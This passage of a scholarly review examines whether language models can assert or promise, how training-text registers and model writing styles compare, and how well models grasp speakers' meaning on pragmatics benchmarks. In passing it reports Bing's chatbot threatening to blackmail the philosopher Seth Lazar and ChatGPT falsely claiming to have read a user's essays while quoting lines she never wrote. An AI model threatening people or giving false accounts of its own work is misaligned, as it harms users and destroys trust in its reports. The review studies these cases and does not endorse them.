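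1. Nothing can learn causal relations from non-causal statistics alone, without some causal assumptions to start from.
2. Language models have only such statistics and start with no causal assumptions.
3. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states and use them to explain behavior, is a grasp of causal relations, such as that fear makes people run away.
4. A speech act requires intentions about other minds. To assert that it is raining, a speaker must intend the hearer to believe it as a result of recognising that very intention.

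It follows that models can neither assert nor promise, since they cannot have intentions about what anyone believes.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* when one observes *x*, from P(*y* | do(*x*)), its probability when someone makes *x* happen. Tiehen's example uses church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to be followed by rain. If so, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) is not. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the prayers caused rain.

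Language models are trained not only on the church records but also on the economists' explanation, reports of drug trials, repair manuals and many accounts of what happened when somebody tried something. These texts describe causes and the results of interventions, which a model could not learn from the church records alone. The second premise is therefore doubtful even for a base model. It is weaker still for assistants trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on what the model itself did. Tiehen mostly takes Pearl's view for granted and acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic.

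Tiehen could still insist that a model learns only which words go together, which is how Tiehen explains why models do well on tests of theory of mind. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", "crying" and "pain" both appear in the text, so a model can learn how they are related without inferring a hidden cause. Some models may well work this way, but that is an empirical claim, and Pearl's argument about what can be learned does not establish it. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for a causal model of mental states and concluded that GPT-4o did not have one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

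Tiehen says it would count against the argument if models regularly lied to people or blackmailed them to reach their goals. He reasons that a system with a theory of mind should use it constantly, so this behaviour would be better evidence of one than any test score. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but Tiehen discounts this because the chatbot never followed up. However, a model could understand people very well without having any goals that would lead it to blackmail them. A model may also persuade people without modelling their minds, so success in influencing people would not show that it has a theory of mind.

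Tiehen concedes that the fourth premise is open to dispute. On some theories, an assertion expresses a belief, and a speaker can express a belief without having any concept of belief. Models might then assert things even if Tiehen is right about everything else.

### Cooperation and closing the tab

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) uses "assertion" more narrowly, to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word as part of a joint inquiry. This requires the ability to cooperate in Grice's sense. Cooperation in turn requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's conversational goal and act accordingly. For instance, if you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help and he says yes, it would be disrespectful in this sense to reply that you were just curious and walk off.

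Almotahari argues that respect within a joint project has to be mutual, because anyone who takes it without returning it is mooching. Someone who walks away while another person is in mid-sentence owes that person an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still responding owes it nothing. If chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would have to return it, so Almotahari concludes that they cannot have it, and therefore are not cooperative speakers and cannot assert.

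The example is convincing, but it may show only that closing the tab does no harm. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no respect because rudeness cannot hurt them. But a model could give great weight to a user's goal even if nothing can hurt the model. Almotahari would reply that giving weight to someone's goal is not really respect, because the obligation to return respect is part of what makes it matter. That reply makes moral standing part of the definition of cooperation, so no evidence about how well models serve users' goals could show that they cooperate.

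### True and false sentences without a speaker

A model's sentences might be true or false even if the model never asserts anything. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that chatbots' sentences are true or false, and that no new theory of meaning is needed to explain this. On their view, social conventions and the mechanical side of language production already allow people's words to differ from what they have in mind. They apply the same account to chatbots, whether or not chatbots have minds or intentions.

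One of Stone and Stojnić's examples is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She asked whether it was actually reading them. ChatGPT said it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had not written. We can call this reply false only if we give it its ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether ChatGPT itself meant anything by it.

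Someone who thinks meaning requires intentions could answer, like Bender and Koller, that readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if ants happened to trace a sentence in the sand. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that maps have no intentions either, but people rely on them and correct them when they are wrong. People also rely on chatbot output and correct its errors, which they would have no reason to do with the ants' sentence.

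### Do models connect assertion with belief?

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without a particular person knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it. This puzzle is known as Moore's paradox, and the usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, while the second half of the sentence denies that belief. Someone who merely reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it.

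Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, examined whether models' judgements depend on the speech act or just on the words. They tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and members of the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, with 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed." They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the statement followed by "but I don't believe that", and asked whether this made sense. The models generally accepted such sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not generally make the models accept them more often.

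In another version, a teacher asked Robin to read the statement from a worksheet and add a comment. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 points when they did not. It rose much less for sentences that were coherent anyway (6 points with reasoning and 15 without). It also changed little for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", in which Robin was not reading anything out (down 4 points with reasoning and up 10 without).

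Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. A listener who did so would follow the rule

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation),

where "∝" means "is proportional to". If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, a listener who hears her say it should rule that situation out. The researchers asked each model separately what Robin might say in each of 12 situations, and which situations she might be in when she said each sentence.

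The answers often did not match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. When asked what she might say, most models ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." But when asked why she might have said it, many of these models accepted that she could be in this situation. When the models reasoned first, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out for the speaker, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning.

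Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The claim that they learned it as a fact about sentences seems too strong, because the worksheet changed the models' judgements while Robin's words stayed the same. The models may instead have learned a rule about assertion that they apply inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that larger proprietary models may do better, and it would help to know how consistent people are on the same questions. The experiment tests judgements about what Robin can assert, so a model could answer every question correctly without asserting anything itself. Many small children would probably fail the test, even though they regularly make assertions.

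### Who has to pay on Friday?

Leighton argues that disputes about whether models really use language come more from rival theories of meaning than from disagreement about what models do. This is only partly true of speech acts, since people also disagree about whether models understand other minds. For each position, the table separates the factual question from the choice of definition. Tiehen explicitly covers promises. The other verdicts come from extending arguments about assertion or meaning to the agent's message.

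| Position | Has the agent promised to pay? | Question about the model | Question of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | No, because it has nothing to lose if the merchant stops trusting it | Does it care about anything? | Must a speaker have something to lose? |
| Williams and Bayne | At most partly | How much does it understand, and how well does it respond to correction? | Can someone partly perform a speech act? |
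| Tiehen | No, because it cannot intend the merchant to believe anything | Has it learned how mental states cause behavior? | Does a promise require intentions about the hearer's mind? |
| Almotahari | No, if promising requires cooperation as asserting does | Can someone treat it unfairly? | Does cooperation have to be mutual? |
| Stone and Stojnić | Undecided, but the sentence means that payment will come on Friday | None | Can a sentence have its ordinary meaning without a speaker's intention? |

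More research on models could change the answers in the third column. It could not settle the fourth.

The merchant still does not know whom to hold responsible. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr starts from the fact that promises and assertions create obligations to particular people. If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you can complain in a way that other people on the street cannot. When a chatbot makes the promise, there may be nobody to complain to. Löhr argues that treating chatbots as proxies does not solve this problem, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Löhr concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility, and prefers the second option.

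In the café case, the proxy view works better than Löhr allows. The owner gave the agent access to her account and sent it to deal with suppliers, much as the father sent his daughter for flour. She already owes the money for the coffee, and if she authorised the agent to agree payment dates, it is natural to hold her to the Friday date as well. Blaming the agent would not help the merchant, because the agent has no money of its own. Leighton warns that if people confuse a model's ability to follow the norms of language with the ability to answer for its output, the companies that build and use these systems may escape responsibility for the harm they cause.

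Löhr's gap is more plausible when a general-purpose chatbot's reply to a user includes "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." Nobody has authorised this promise the way the café owner might authorise a payment date, and the chatbot may have no way to keep it.

The merchant may not know that a model wrote to him. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives a promise by email has been promised anything, now that it is harder to be confident that a person wrote it. The owner has to pay whether she made the promise herself or authorised the agent to make it, so the merchant does not need to find out which of them wrote the message.

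## The purposes found in training text and in model writing

Language models learn to write from text that people wrote for their own reasons. The count of redundant sentences by Merrill and colleagues gave some idea of what people do with single sentences. For whole documents, researchers usually sort texts by register, since a register's name often indicates what its texts are for.

### What web text is for

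Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used the English part of HPLT v2, a public collection of web pages for training language models. A classifier had labeled each page with whichever of nine main registers seemed to fit. The table shows the approximate size of each register. The last column comes from an experiment in which Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each register.

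| Register | Typical texts | Billions of tokens | Average test score of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Encyclopedias, information sites | 695 | 43.7% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 44.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 39.3% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 44.7% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 43.1% |
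| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 37.4% |
| How-to instructions | Recipes, manuals | 100 | 44.7% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 42.2% |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 20 | 35.8% |

A page can have several labels or none, so the sizes do not add up to the whole collection. Still, the open web gives a model a lot of training text that was written to persuade. Advertising and opinion each take up about four times as much text as instruction. No label in the table corresponds to bargaining. People mostly bargain in speech or private messages, so a model probably has to learn about it from occasional examples in forums, interviews and fiction.

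The labels are only a rough guide to purpose. "Machine translation" describes how a text was produced rather than its purpose. A classifier could reasonably label a company's help page as instructions, although the company wrote it to stop customers from leaving. The sizes of the registers may also differ from those in commercial models' training data. Myntti and colleagues chose a lightly cleaned version of the collection because cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others, and many developers filter their data more heavily.

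### Training on one register at a time

Each model had 1.71 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Myntti and colleagues had to repeat small registers, so one model went through the spoken texts about three times. They then gave the models nine multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 31% on average. The models are very small by current standards, and even one trained on a random sample of the whole collection scored only 45.7%.

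Different registers helped with different tests. The model trained on instructions beat almost all the others at physical common sense and choosing the right ending for a passage, but it was among the worst on general knowledge. Informational description was best for science questions and for an exam covering 57 subjects. Opinion did surprisingly well, especially on everyday knowledge, social situations and working out who a pronoun refers to. Narrative was also good for pronouns and social situations, but it barely beat guessing on the harder science questions.

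Of the nine tests, the one on social situations is closest to the subject of purpose, because it includes questions about why somebody acted as they did. The narrative model's score on it rose by about 3 percentage points between the first saved checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, and the last. No model gained more, but one trained on pages that were both informational and instructional gained about as much. So the experiment gives little reason to think that stories are better for social reasoning than pages that explain how to do something.

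These gains are also hard to attribute to the purposes of the texts, because registers differ in subject matter too. How-to articles often mention pans, screws and glue, and a model could learn how such objects behave from these articles even if they had been written to amuse people.

The advertising model was one of the weakest and did worse than guessing on the harder science questions. But none of the nine tests measured persuading or bargaining, so nobody knows whether it would have written better advertisements than the other models. Myntti and colleagues make a similar point about their lyrical model, which was not tested on writing poems. Developers use tests like these to decide which text to keep, so they could remove most of the advertising from a training set without checking how this affected the model's ability to sell things.

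Mixtures did better than single registers. The best mixture, which combined instructions, description, opinion, and pages that were both informational and instructional, scored 47.5%. Without opinion, it scored 46.6%. Adding narrative to the best mixture lowered its score to 47.2%, and adding forums as well lowered it to 46.4%. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, so differences this small could be partly due to chance. They also kept the total amount of text fixed, so adding forums meant using less of everything else.

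### How often text describes people's motives

Writers sometimes state outright why people do things, as when a novelist explains that a character was hinting. How much a model can learn about purposes from these explanations depends partly on how common they are.

In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) looked for features of narrative in Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. They rated three-sentence passages on 12 features, including how central a character's thoughts, reasoning and motives were to the passage and how far the passage took a particular character's point of view. People rated 400 passages, and a language model then rated thousands more. The researchers used the model's ratings to train small classifiers, which scored about 13 million passages.

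Scores for features about characters clustered near 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the sample deliberately included more narrative than Dolma as a whole. Passages about what somebody was thinking therefore seem to be uncommon on the web. But even if they made up only 1% of Dolma, they would total 30 billion tokens.

Reddit and the old books of Project Gutenberg scored high on point of view and conflict, while Wikipedia scored low on both. But documents from the same source varied almost as much as documents from the whole corpus, so adding more Reddit would be an unreliable way to add more motives. Johnson and colleagues did not train any models on different amounts of narrative, so their study shows what is available to learn from but not how much a model learns from it.

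### How to get from grammar to function

Most comparisons of human and model writing use a method that the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). It has four steps:

1. Software counts 67 features in each text, such as past-tense verbs, the word "you" and nouns made from verbs ("closure" from "close"), and converts most of the counts to rates per 1,000 words.
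2. A statistical technique called factor analysis finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together across many texts. Each group is a dimension. Every feature has a loading on it, a number that indicates how strongly the feature belongs to the group and in which direction.
3. A linguist works out what the features in a group are good for. Past-tense verbs and "he" or "she" are both useful for telling stories, so Biber called their dimension narrative.
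4. The software gives each text a score on each dimension.

In a simple version of the last step, the score is the sum, over the features in the group, of

*s* × (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation,

where *s* is +1 for features with positive loadings and −1 for features with negative ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate normally varies, stops very common features from swamping rare ones.

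Biber's first dimension runs from informational text to what Biber called involved text, in which people deal with each other directly. Here is a calculation with three of its features and invented numbers, for a long chat between two shop assistants and a report to the shop's owner:

| Feature | *s* | Average rate | Standard deviation | Chat | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" and "your" | +1 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
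| Verbs such as "think" and "believe" | +1 | 18 | 10 | 38 | 8 |
| Nouns | −1 | 180 | 36 | 144 | 252 |
| Score | | | | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | −1 − 1 − 2 = −4 |

The chat is much more involved than the report, as one would expect.

The fourth of the six dimensions Biber found is called "overt expression of persuasion". A text's score on it rises with infinitives, "if" clauses and words such as "will", "should" and "might". The name describes what these features tend to do across many texts, and a particular text may not fit the pattern. A baker who writes "If you want a crisp crust, you should heat the oven first" uses several of them but may only be explaining how to make bread. The advertisement "Fresh bread, half price after five" is meant to persuade customers but uses none of them.

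### Continuing what somebody else began

The largest of these comparisons started with 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and podcast transcripts. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of each text and had them write the next 500. They then compared 66 of Biber's features in the models' continuations with those in the human author's own continuation. Two of the models were base versions of Llama 3. The other four, two tuned versions of Llama 3 and two versions of GPT-4o, had been post-trained, and Reinhart and colleagues told them to match the style, tone and diction of the original.

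The base models used most features at about the same rate as people, but the tuned models did not, despite their instructions. GPT-4o used present participle clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives 2.1 times as often, and passives that omit who did the action about half as often. The tuned models wrote in this dense, noun-heavy style even for informal speech. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

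A classifier given only the 66 features identified which of the seven sources wrote a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It mostly erred by confusing two sizes of the same kind of model, and it mistook only about 4% of the models' texts for human ones. Models also keep their own styles when they imitate particular people. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that when six models imitated individual reviewers, each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster.

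The second half of a human text may also differ in style from the first. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, allowed for this in a similar experiment with British texts. They measured how far each model's continuations were from the human ones on Biber's six dimensions, and compared this with the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human continuations, and overall it differed from them about as much as the two halves differed from each other.

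This is good evidence that predicting the next word is enough for a model to learn the grammatical form of many registers. Recent base models may have been trained on text written by assistants, which could explain their results, but davinci-002, an older base model whose training data ended in 2021, also did well. Most models failed on the dimension that separates explicit references from ones that depend on the situation, such as "over there", but davinci-002 did especially well on it.

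The amount of text available in a language seems to matter too. In Czech, the best model was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English, and most of the base models could not produce usable Czech.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) report in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* that they had to tell tuned models to continue a text, because otherwise the models tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it. An assistant given half of a memoir treats it as something a user wants help with, whereas a base model writes more of it. Post-training therefore changes how a model writes and also what it does with a text. The second change may matter more for purpose than the extra nouns do, and Biber's method would not detect it.

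The comparison between base and tuned models is not entirely fair, since only the tuned ones had to follow an instruction. It also doesn't show which part of post-training changed the style. GPT-4o and the tuned Llama models also differ from each other in style. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the people who rated the models' answers may have had different preferences, or that the developers may have tuned the models on different tasks, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

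How well a model seems to imitate people also depends on the genre. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, took 100 texts from each of six genres in Reinhart and colleagues' collection. A program picked whichever continuation, human or model, was closer in style to the opening. It picked the human one every time for podcast transcripts, but only 55% of the time for academic articles, where chance would give 50%. The result for academic articles may reflect the genre's prose, which is already dense and full of nouns, more than the models' ability to adapt.

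### Starting from the situation

A model that continues a text can copy its style without working out what the style is for. To avoid this, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, described a situation to the model and left it to find a suitable style. For stories, they told the model that it was taking part in an online creative writing forum and gave it another member's story idea. They did the same for conversations, academic introductions, news reports and how-to articles. This is a better test than continuation of whether a model can choose a form that suits a purpose.

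For each register, they compared 600 human texts with 600 from each of seven tuned models, including versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They measured the distance between two collections of texts, *H* (human) and *M* (model), as

average *k*(*h*, *h*′) + average *k*(*m*, *m*′) − 2 × average *k*(*h*, *m*).

Here *k* measures how similar two texts are on Biber's features. The first two terms are the average similarity within each collection, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two collections. If the models wrote just like people, a model's text would be as similar to a human text as human texts are to each other, and the distance would be close to zero.

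Two random samples of human texts were nearly always less than about 0.0025 apart. Every model was further than that from the human texts in every register. The models were generally furthest from people in conversation, where they all wrote in a less involved style. In four of the five registers, their texts generally varied less than the human ones. Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only slightly, though it helped one of the smaller Llama models a lot with stories and news. This model could evidently write more like people than it did by default, so at least some of the difference is not due to inability.

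An older study, *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found that ChatGPT made little distinction between registers. It compared 50 argumentative essays by college students and 50 Wikipedia articles with texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics in 2023. The first analysis covered 27 very common words, such as "the", "not" and "that", and found two main patterns. The students' essays differed sharply from the Wikipedia articles on both patterns, but ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia articles were indistinguishable on the stronger one. In a second analysis, using Biber's method, both kinds of ChatGPT text were about as dense with information as the human Wikipedia articles.

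However, these results come from a prompt that told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay, without saying that the essay should argue for anything. When another prompt asked for an "argumentative" essay, ChatGPT's essays differed clearly from its encyclopedia articles on the stronger pattern, though still less than the human texts differed from each other. Dentella and colleagues say that only the wording changed between the prompts, but that wording included the purpose of the essay. ChatGPT may have written like an encyclopedia partly because the first prompt didn't tell it to persuade anyone. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as the length they asked for, so testing this would take a separate experiment.

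### When the right form does the wrong job

Variation between registers, which Dentella and colleagues treat as "a proxy for communicative intent", is a poor proxy. A student used to reading encyclopedias may write a stiff, impersonal essay and still badly want to convince the reader. A system can also match the average style of a register while writing something useless. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, base models came closest to human style, yet one of them repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text.

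*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* news reports with ones that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. The human paragraphs had more names, measurements and phrases such as "critics said". Newer tuned models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older base models, and they tended to avoid specifics. The two groups of models differed in age, tuning and prompt, so the cause is unclear.

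Gude and colleagues suggest that the newer models were careful about facts. If so, their departure from the usual form of news may have served the purpose of news better. A model given only a headline has no information about what any critics said. Inventing critics could make its paragraph look more like a newspaper's, but it would mislead readers who wanted to know what had happened.

The persuasion dimension raises a similar problem. Nieth and colleagues found that human how-to articles and stories tended to score higher on it than the models' texts. The human writers might have pushed their readers harder, or they might equally have written "if you want to" and "you should" more often while giving instructions. Nieth and colleagues acknowledge that the most human-like texts on their measure may not be accurate or tell a convincing story.

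Style can still affect how well a text serves its purpose. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with help from language models had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Even when a model had to make only minimal edits, it removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns. People who revised essays themselves typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

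Many of the missing pronouns came from arguments based on the writer's own experience, which the models replaced with impersonal arguments. Suppose a woman writes to the council that she has fallen twice on the steps outside the library. A model might change this to say that the condition of the steps presents a significant safety risk to residents. Both versions are requests to repair the steps, but only the original gives the council evidence that somebody has been hurt.

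This is compatible with the results of a larger study. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. The two versions of the letter also have roughly the same overall meaning, but they differ in rhetorical function, because the sentence about falling was there to make the council believe the complaint.

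None of these studies tested the texts on readers, so they cannot show whether the council would be more likely to repair the steps after reading the original letter. Similarly, counting "should" and "if" in the how-to articles cannot show whether a model's instructions are any good. Researchers could test that by asking people to put up a shelf using the instructions.

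## Tests of whether models understand what a speaker means

A model that can write in the right style for a situation may still misunderstand what someone else says in it. To test this, researchers usually describe a short scene, quote a remark from it and ask the model what the speaker meant. Good answers show that the model recognises a purpose, which is only one of the four senses of learning a purpose.

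### "Are you going out?"

Several recent tests build on one by Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. In one item, a man called Nate is on his way out of the house. The garbage bag is full, and his wife points to it and says, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose between four accounts of what she wants, which amount to:

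1. for Nate to take out the garbage
2. to find out what Nate's plans are
3. for Nate to invite friends home
4. for Nate to be with his family more

The second option is the literal reading. The last two are distractors for a reader who only notices loose associations or similar words.

Nate's wife is literally asking about his plans, but she can see that he is leaving, so the answer would tell her very little. She is also pointing at the bag, which has nothing to do with his plans unless she wants something done about it. If he is going out anyway, he can easily take it with him. People often make a request by asking whether the hearer is in a position to do something, as in "Can you pass the salt?", so the first option explains both her words and her pointing. If she had called the same words from upstairs after hearing him pick up his keys, the second option would be the natural one.

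The test covered seven phenomena, with 20 to 40 items for each. Besides indirect requests, there were lies, irony, metaphors, jokes, replies that break one of Grice's maxims, and pairs of sentences that may or may not fit together. Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people. The smallest models, including GPT-2, were no better than chance. The best, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some tasks but did worst on irony, jokes and broken maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time. When the larger models were wrong, they mostly chose the literal reading, as people did, so they probably understood the words and missed the point. (Small models did better after instruction tuning in *PUB* (2024), another early benchmark, but this advantage shrank with size.)

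These scores are now of historical interest, but Hu and colleagues also suggested how a model could learn about indirect requests from text. Writers rarely explain that "It's cold in here" is a request, but they may well mention that somebody then closed the window, and a model can learn to connect the remark with that result.

A model can also choose the right answer without following the reasoning about Nate's wife. Only the first option mentions the garbage, so matching words would be enough. Hu and colleagues ran two checks for shortcuts. In the first, they removed the story and left only the remark and the question. People and the three best models both got much worse at irony, since "It is so pleasant here" could be sincere or ironic. Their scores fell less on indirect requests, some of which are conventional enough to understand without a story. In the second, they shuffled the words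 of the story, and the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, but this result suggests that the models relied partly on which words were present.

### Where newer models stand

The best recent evidence comes from Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*. They adapted items on the same seven phenomena into Chinese and gave both versions to eight models, with the models' built-in reasoning turned off or minimised. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% in English and 95% in Chinese. On indirect requests, it got 97% right in English and all of them right in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 88% in English and 89% in Chinese, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 57% and 38%.

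Cao and colleagues also wrote harder items using dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these items.

| | English jokes | English irony | English maxims | Chinese jokes | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
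| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 90 | 91 |

All eight models did worse on average with television dialogue than with the invented scenes, but Gemini still beat the native speakers in five of the six columns. The human scores come from only ten people per language, and each column covers 20 items, so a five-point gap is one item. I think a good 2026 model is about as good as an educated native speaker at this kind of question, but these results don't show that it is better.

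Some of Gemini's success may come from memory, since the English scenes and the scripts of the American series had both been online for years. Cao and colleagues condensed the scenes and changed the characters' names to make the dialogue harder to recognise. This control is weakest for the jokes, where the correct answer is the original punchline, so a model could choose it by remembering the episode without understanding the joke. The researchers wrote the answer options for irony and maxims themselves, so remembering the script would help less with those questions.

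The benchmark also has, in each language, 718 short exchanges where someone answers a question indirectly, and the model decides whether the answer means yes or no. Gemini got only 86% in English and 89% in Chinese, though this seems the easiest of the tasks. There is no human score to compare these with.

The results in the two languages suggest that exposure matters. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the other four averaged 66% and 56%. Cao and colleagues treat this only as an association, because the two groups differ in more than their training text. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if custom explains some of what Grice attributed to reason. *VakyArth* (2026) extends such tests to four Indic languages and adds a translation task, on which a model can fail by writing fluent English that loses what the speaker implied.

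### The same question in different scenes

A stricter test keeps the words fixed and varies the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with 300 everyday questions, each placed in several scenes. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father says it to his daughter while she is playing a computer game, but when a panicked student says it to her classmates, it shows that she has not done hers. Most of the wrong options for one scene would be right in another, so a model cannot succeed by learning what a question usually means.

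A model could still answer some items correctly by matching words. In one item, a timid guest asks a host who is sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The options include offering to turn on the heater and telling the host to put on a jacket, but only the correct option, a request to close the window, contains the word "window".

On the 400 hardest items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, with OpenAI's o3 the highest, and people averaged 88%. None of the models is recent; the newest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap is partly due to how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer, which guarantees a human average of at least 80%. They then picked the hard items partly because models and people had disagreed about them. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o reached 82% with the right prompt.

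The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People interpreted this as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as saying that the younger sibling clearly couldn't cope. In another scene, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for it to be turned down. People interpreted this as a request to lower the volume, while a model interpreted it as an apology.

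Models tested on DRInQ read too much into remarks, whereas in PILAPS their most common mistake was to take remarks too literally. About 79% of the models' errors on the invented English scenes were literal readings. On ironic Chinese dialogue, 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's. The two findings are compatible because the tests offer different wrong answers. Most of the wrong options in DRInQ are non-literal, so a model that errs will usually seem to over-interpret. In PILAPS, prompting models to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of their errors that were literal, but it made Gemini slightly less accurate overall.

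### When people disagree about the answer

Arai and Ren discarded items on which people disagreed, which made their answers more trustworthy but prevented them from testing whether models are unsure when people are. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) keeps the disagreement by using a party game. A speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue that a listener uses to guess the number. One person gave the clue "Early winter" for 70 on the scale from hot to cold, and 40 other people's guesses averaged 76.

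The largest models guessed about as accurately as people, and their average guesses correlated with the human averages at above 0.9. But each model's guesses varied less than people's. The models had learned roughly what people mean by "early winter", but not how much people differ about it. When a user's remark could reasonably mean two things, a model that confidently assumes the more popular reading will sometimes be wrong when it should have asked.

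### Implications that a speaker takes back

Grice held that speakers can cancel an implicature. Suppose Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and she says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo will infer that he could help by buying them. If Aya then adds that Cai must have dealt with it by now, Bo should drop that inference.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures with a cancelling remark for each. Let *b* be the implied belief, *u* the first remark and *v* the one that cancels it. They counted a model as recognising the implicature if

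P(*b* | *u*) > P(not *b* | *u*),

and as recognising the cancellation if

P(*b* | *u*, *v*) < P(*b* | *u*).

The table shows how often people and some of the highest-scoring models recognised the implicature before it was cancelled.

| Kind of implicature | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Causal links in news articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
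| Two-line conversations, mostly invented | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score for "some" is very weak evidence that the models understood what the speaker meant. As a control, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked the models whether the implied belief was true without showing them the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "not all" item right. In one item, a speaker says that some places "nail them for tax", and anyone would guess that not all places do, even without reading the conversation. The models may also have understood the remark, but they could have answered these items correctly without understanding it.

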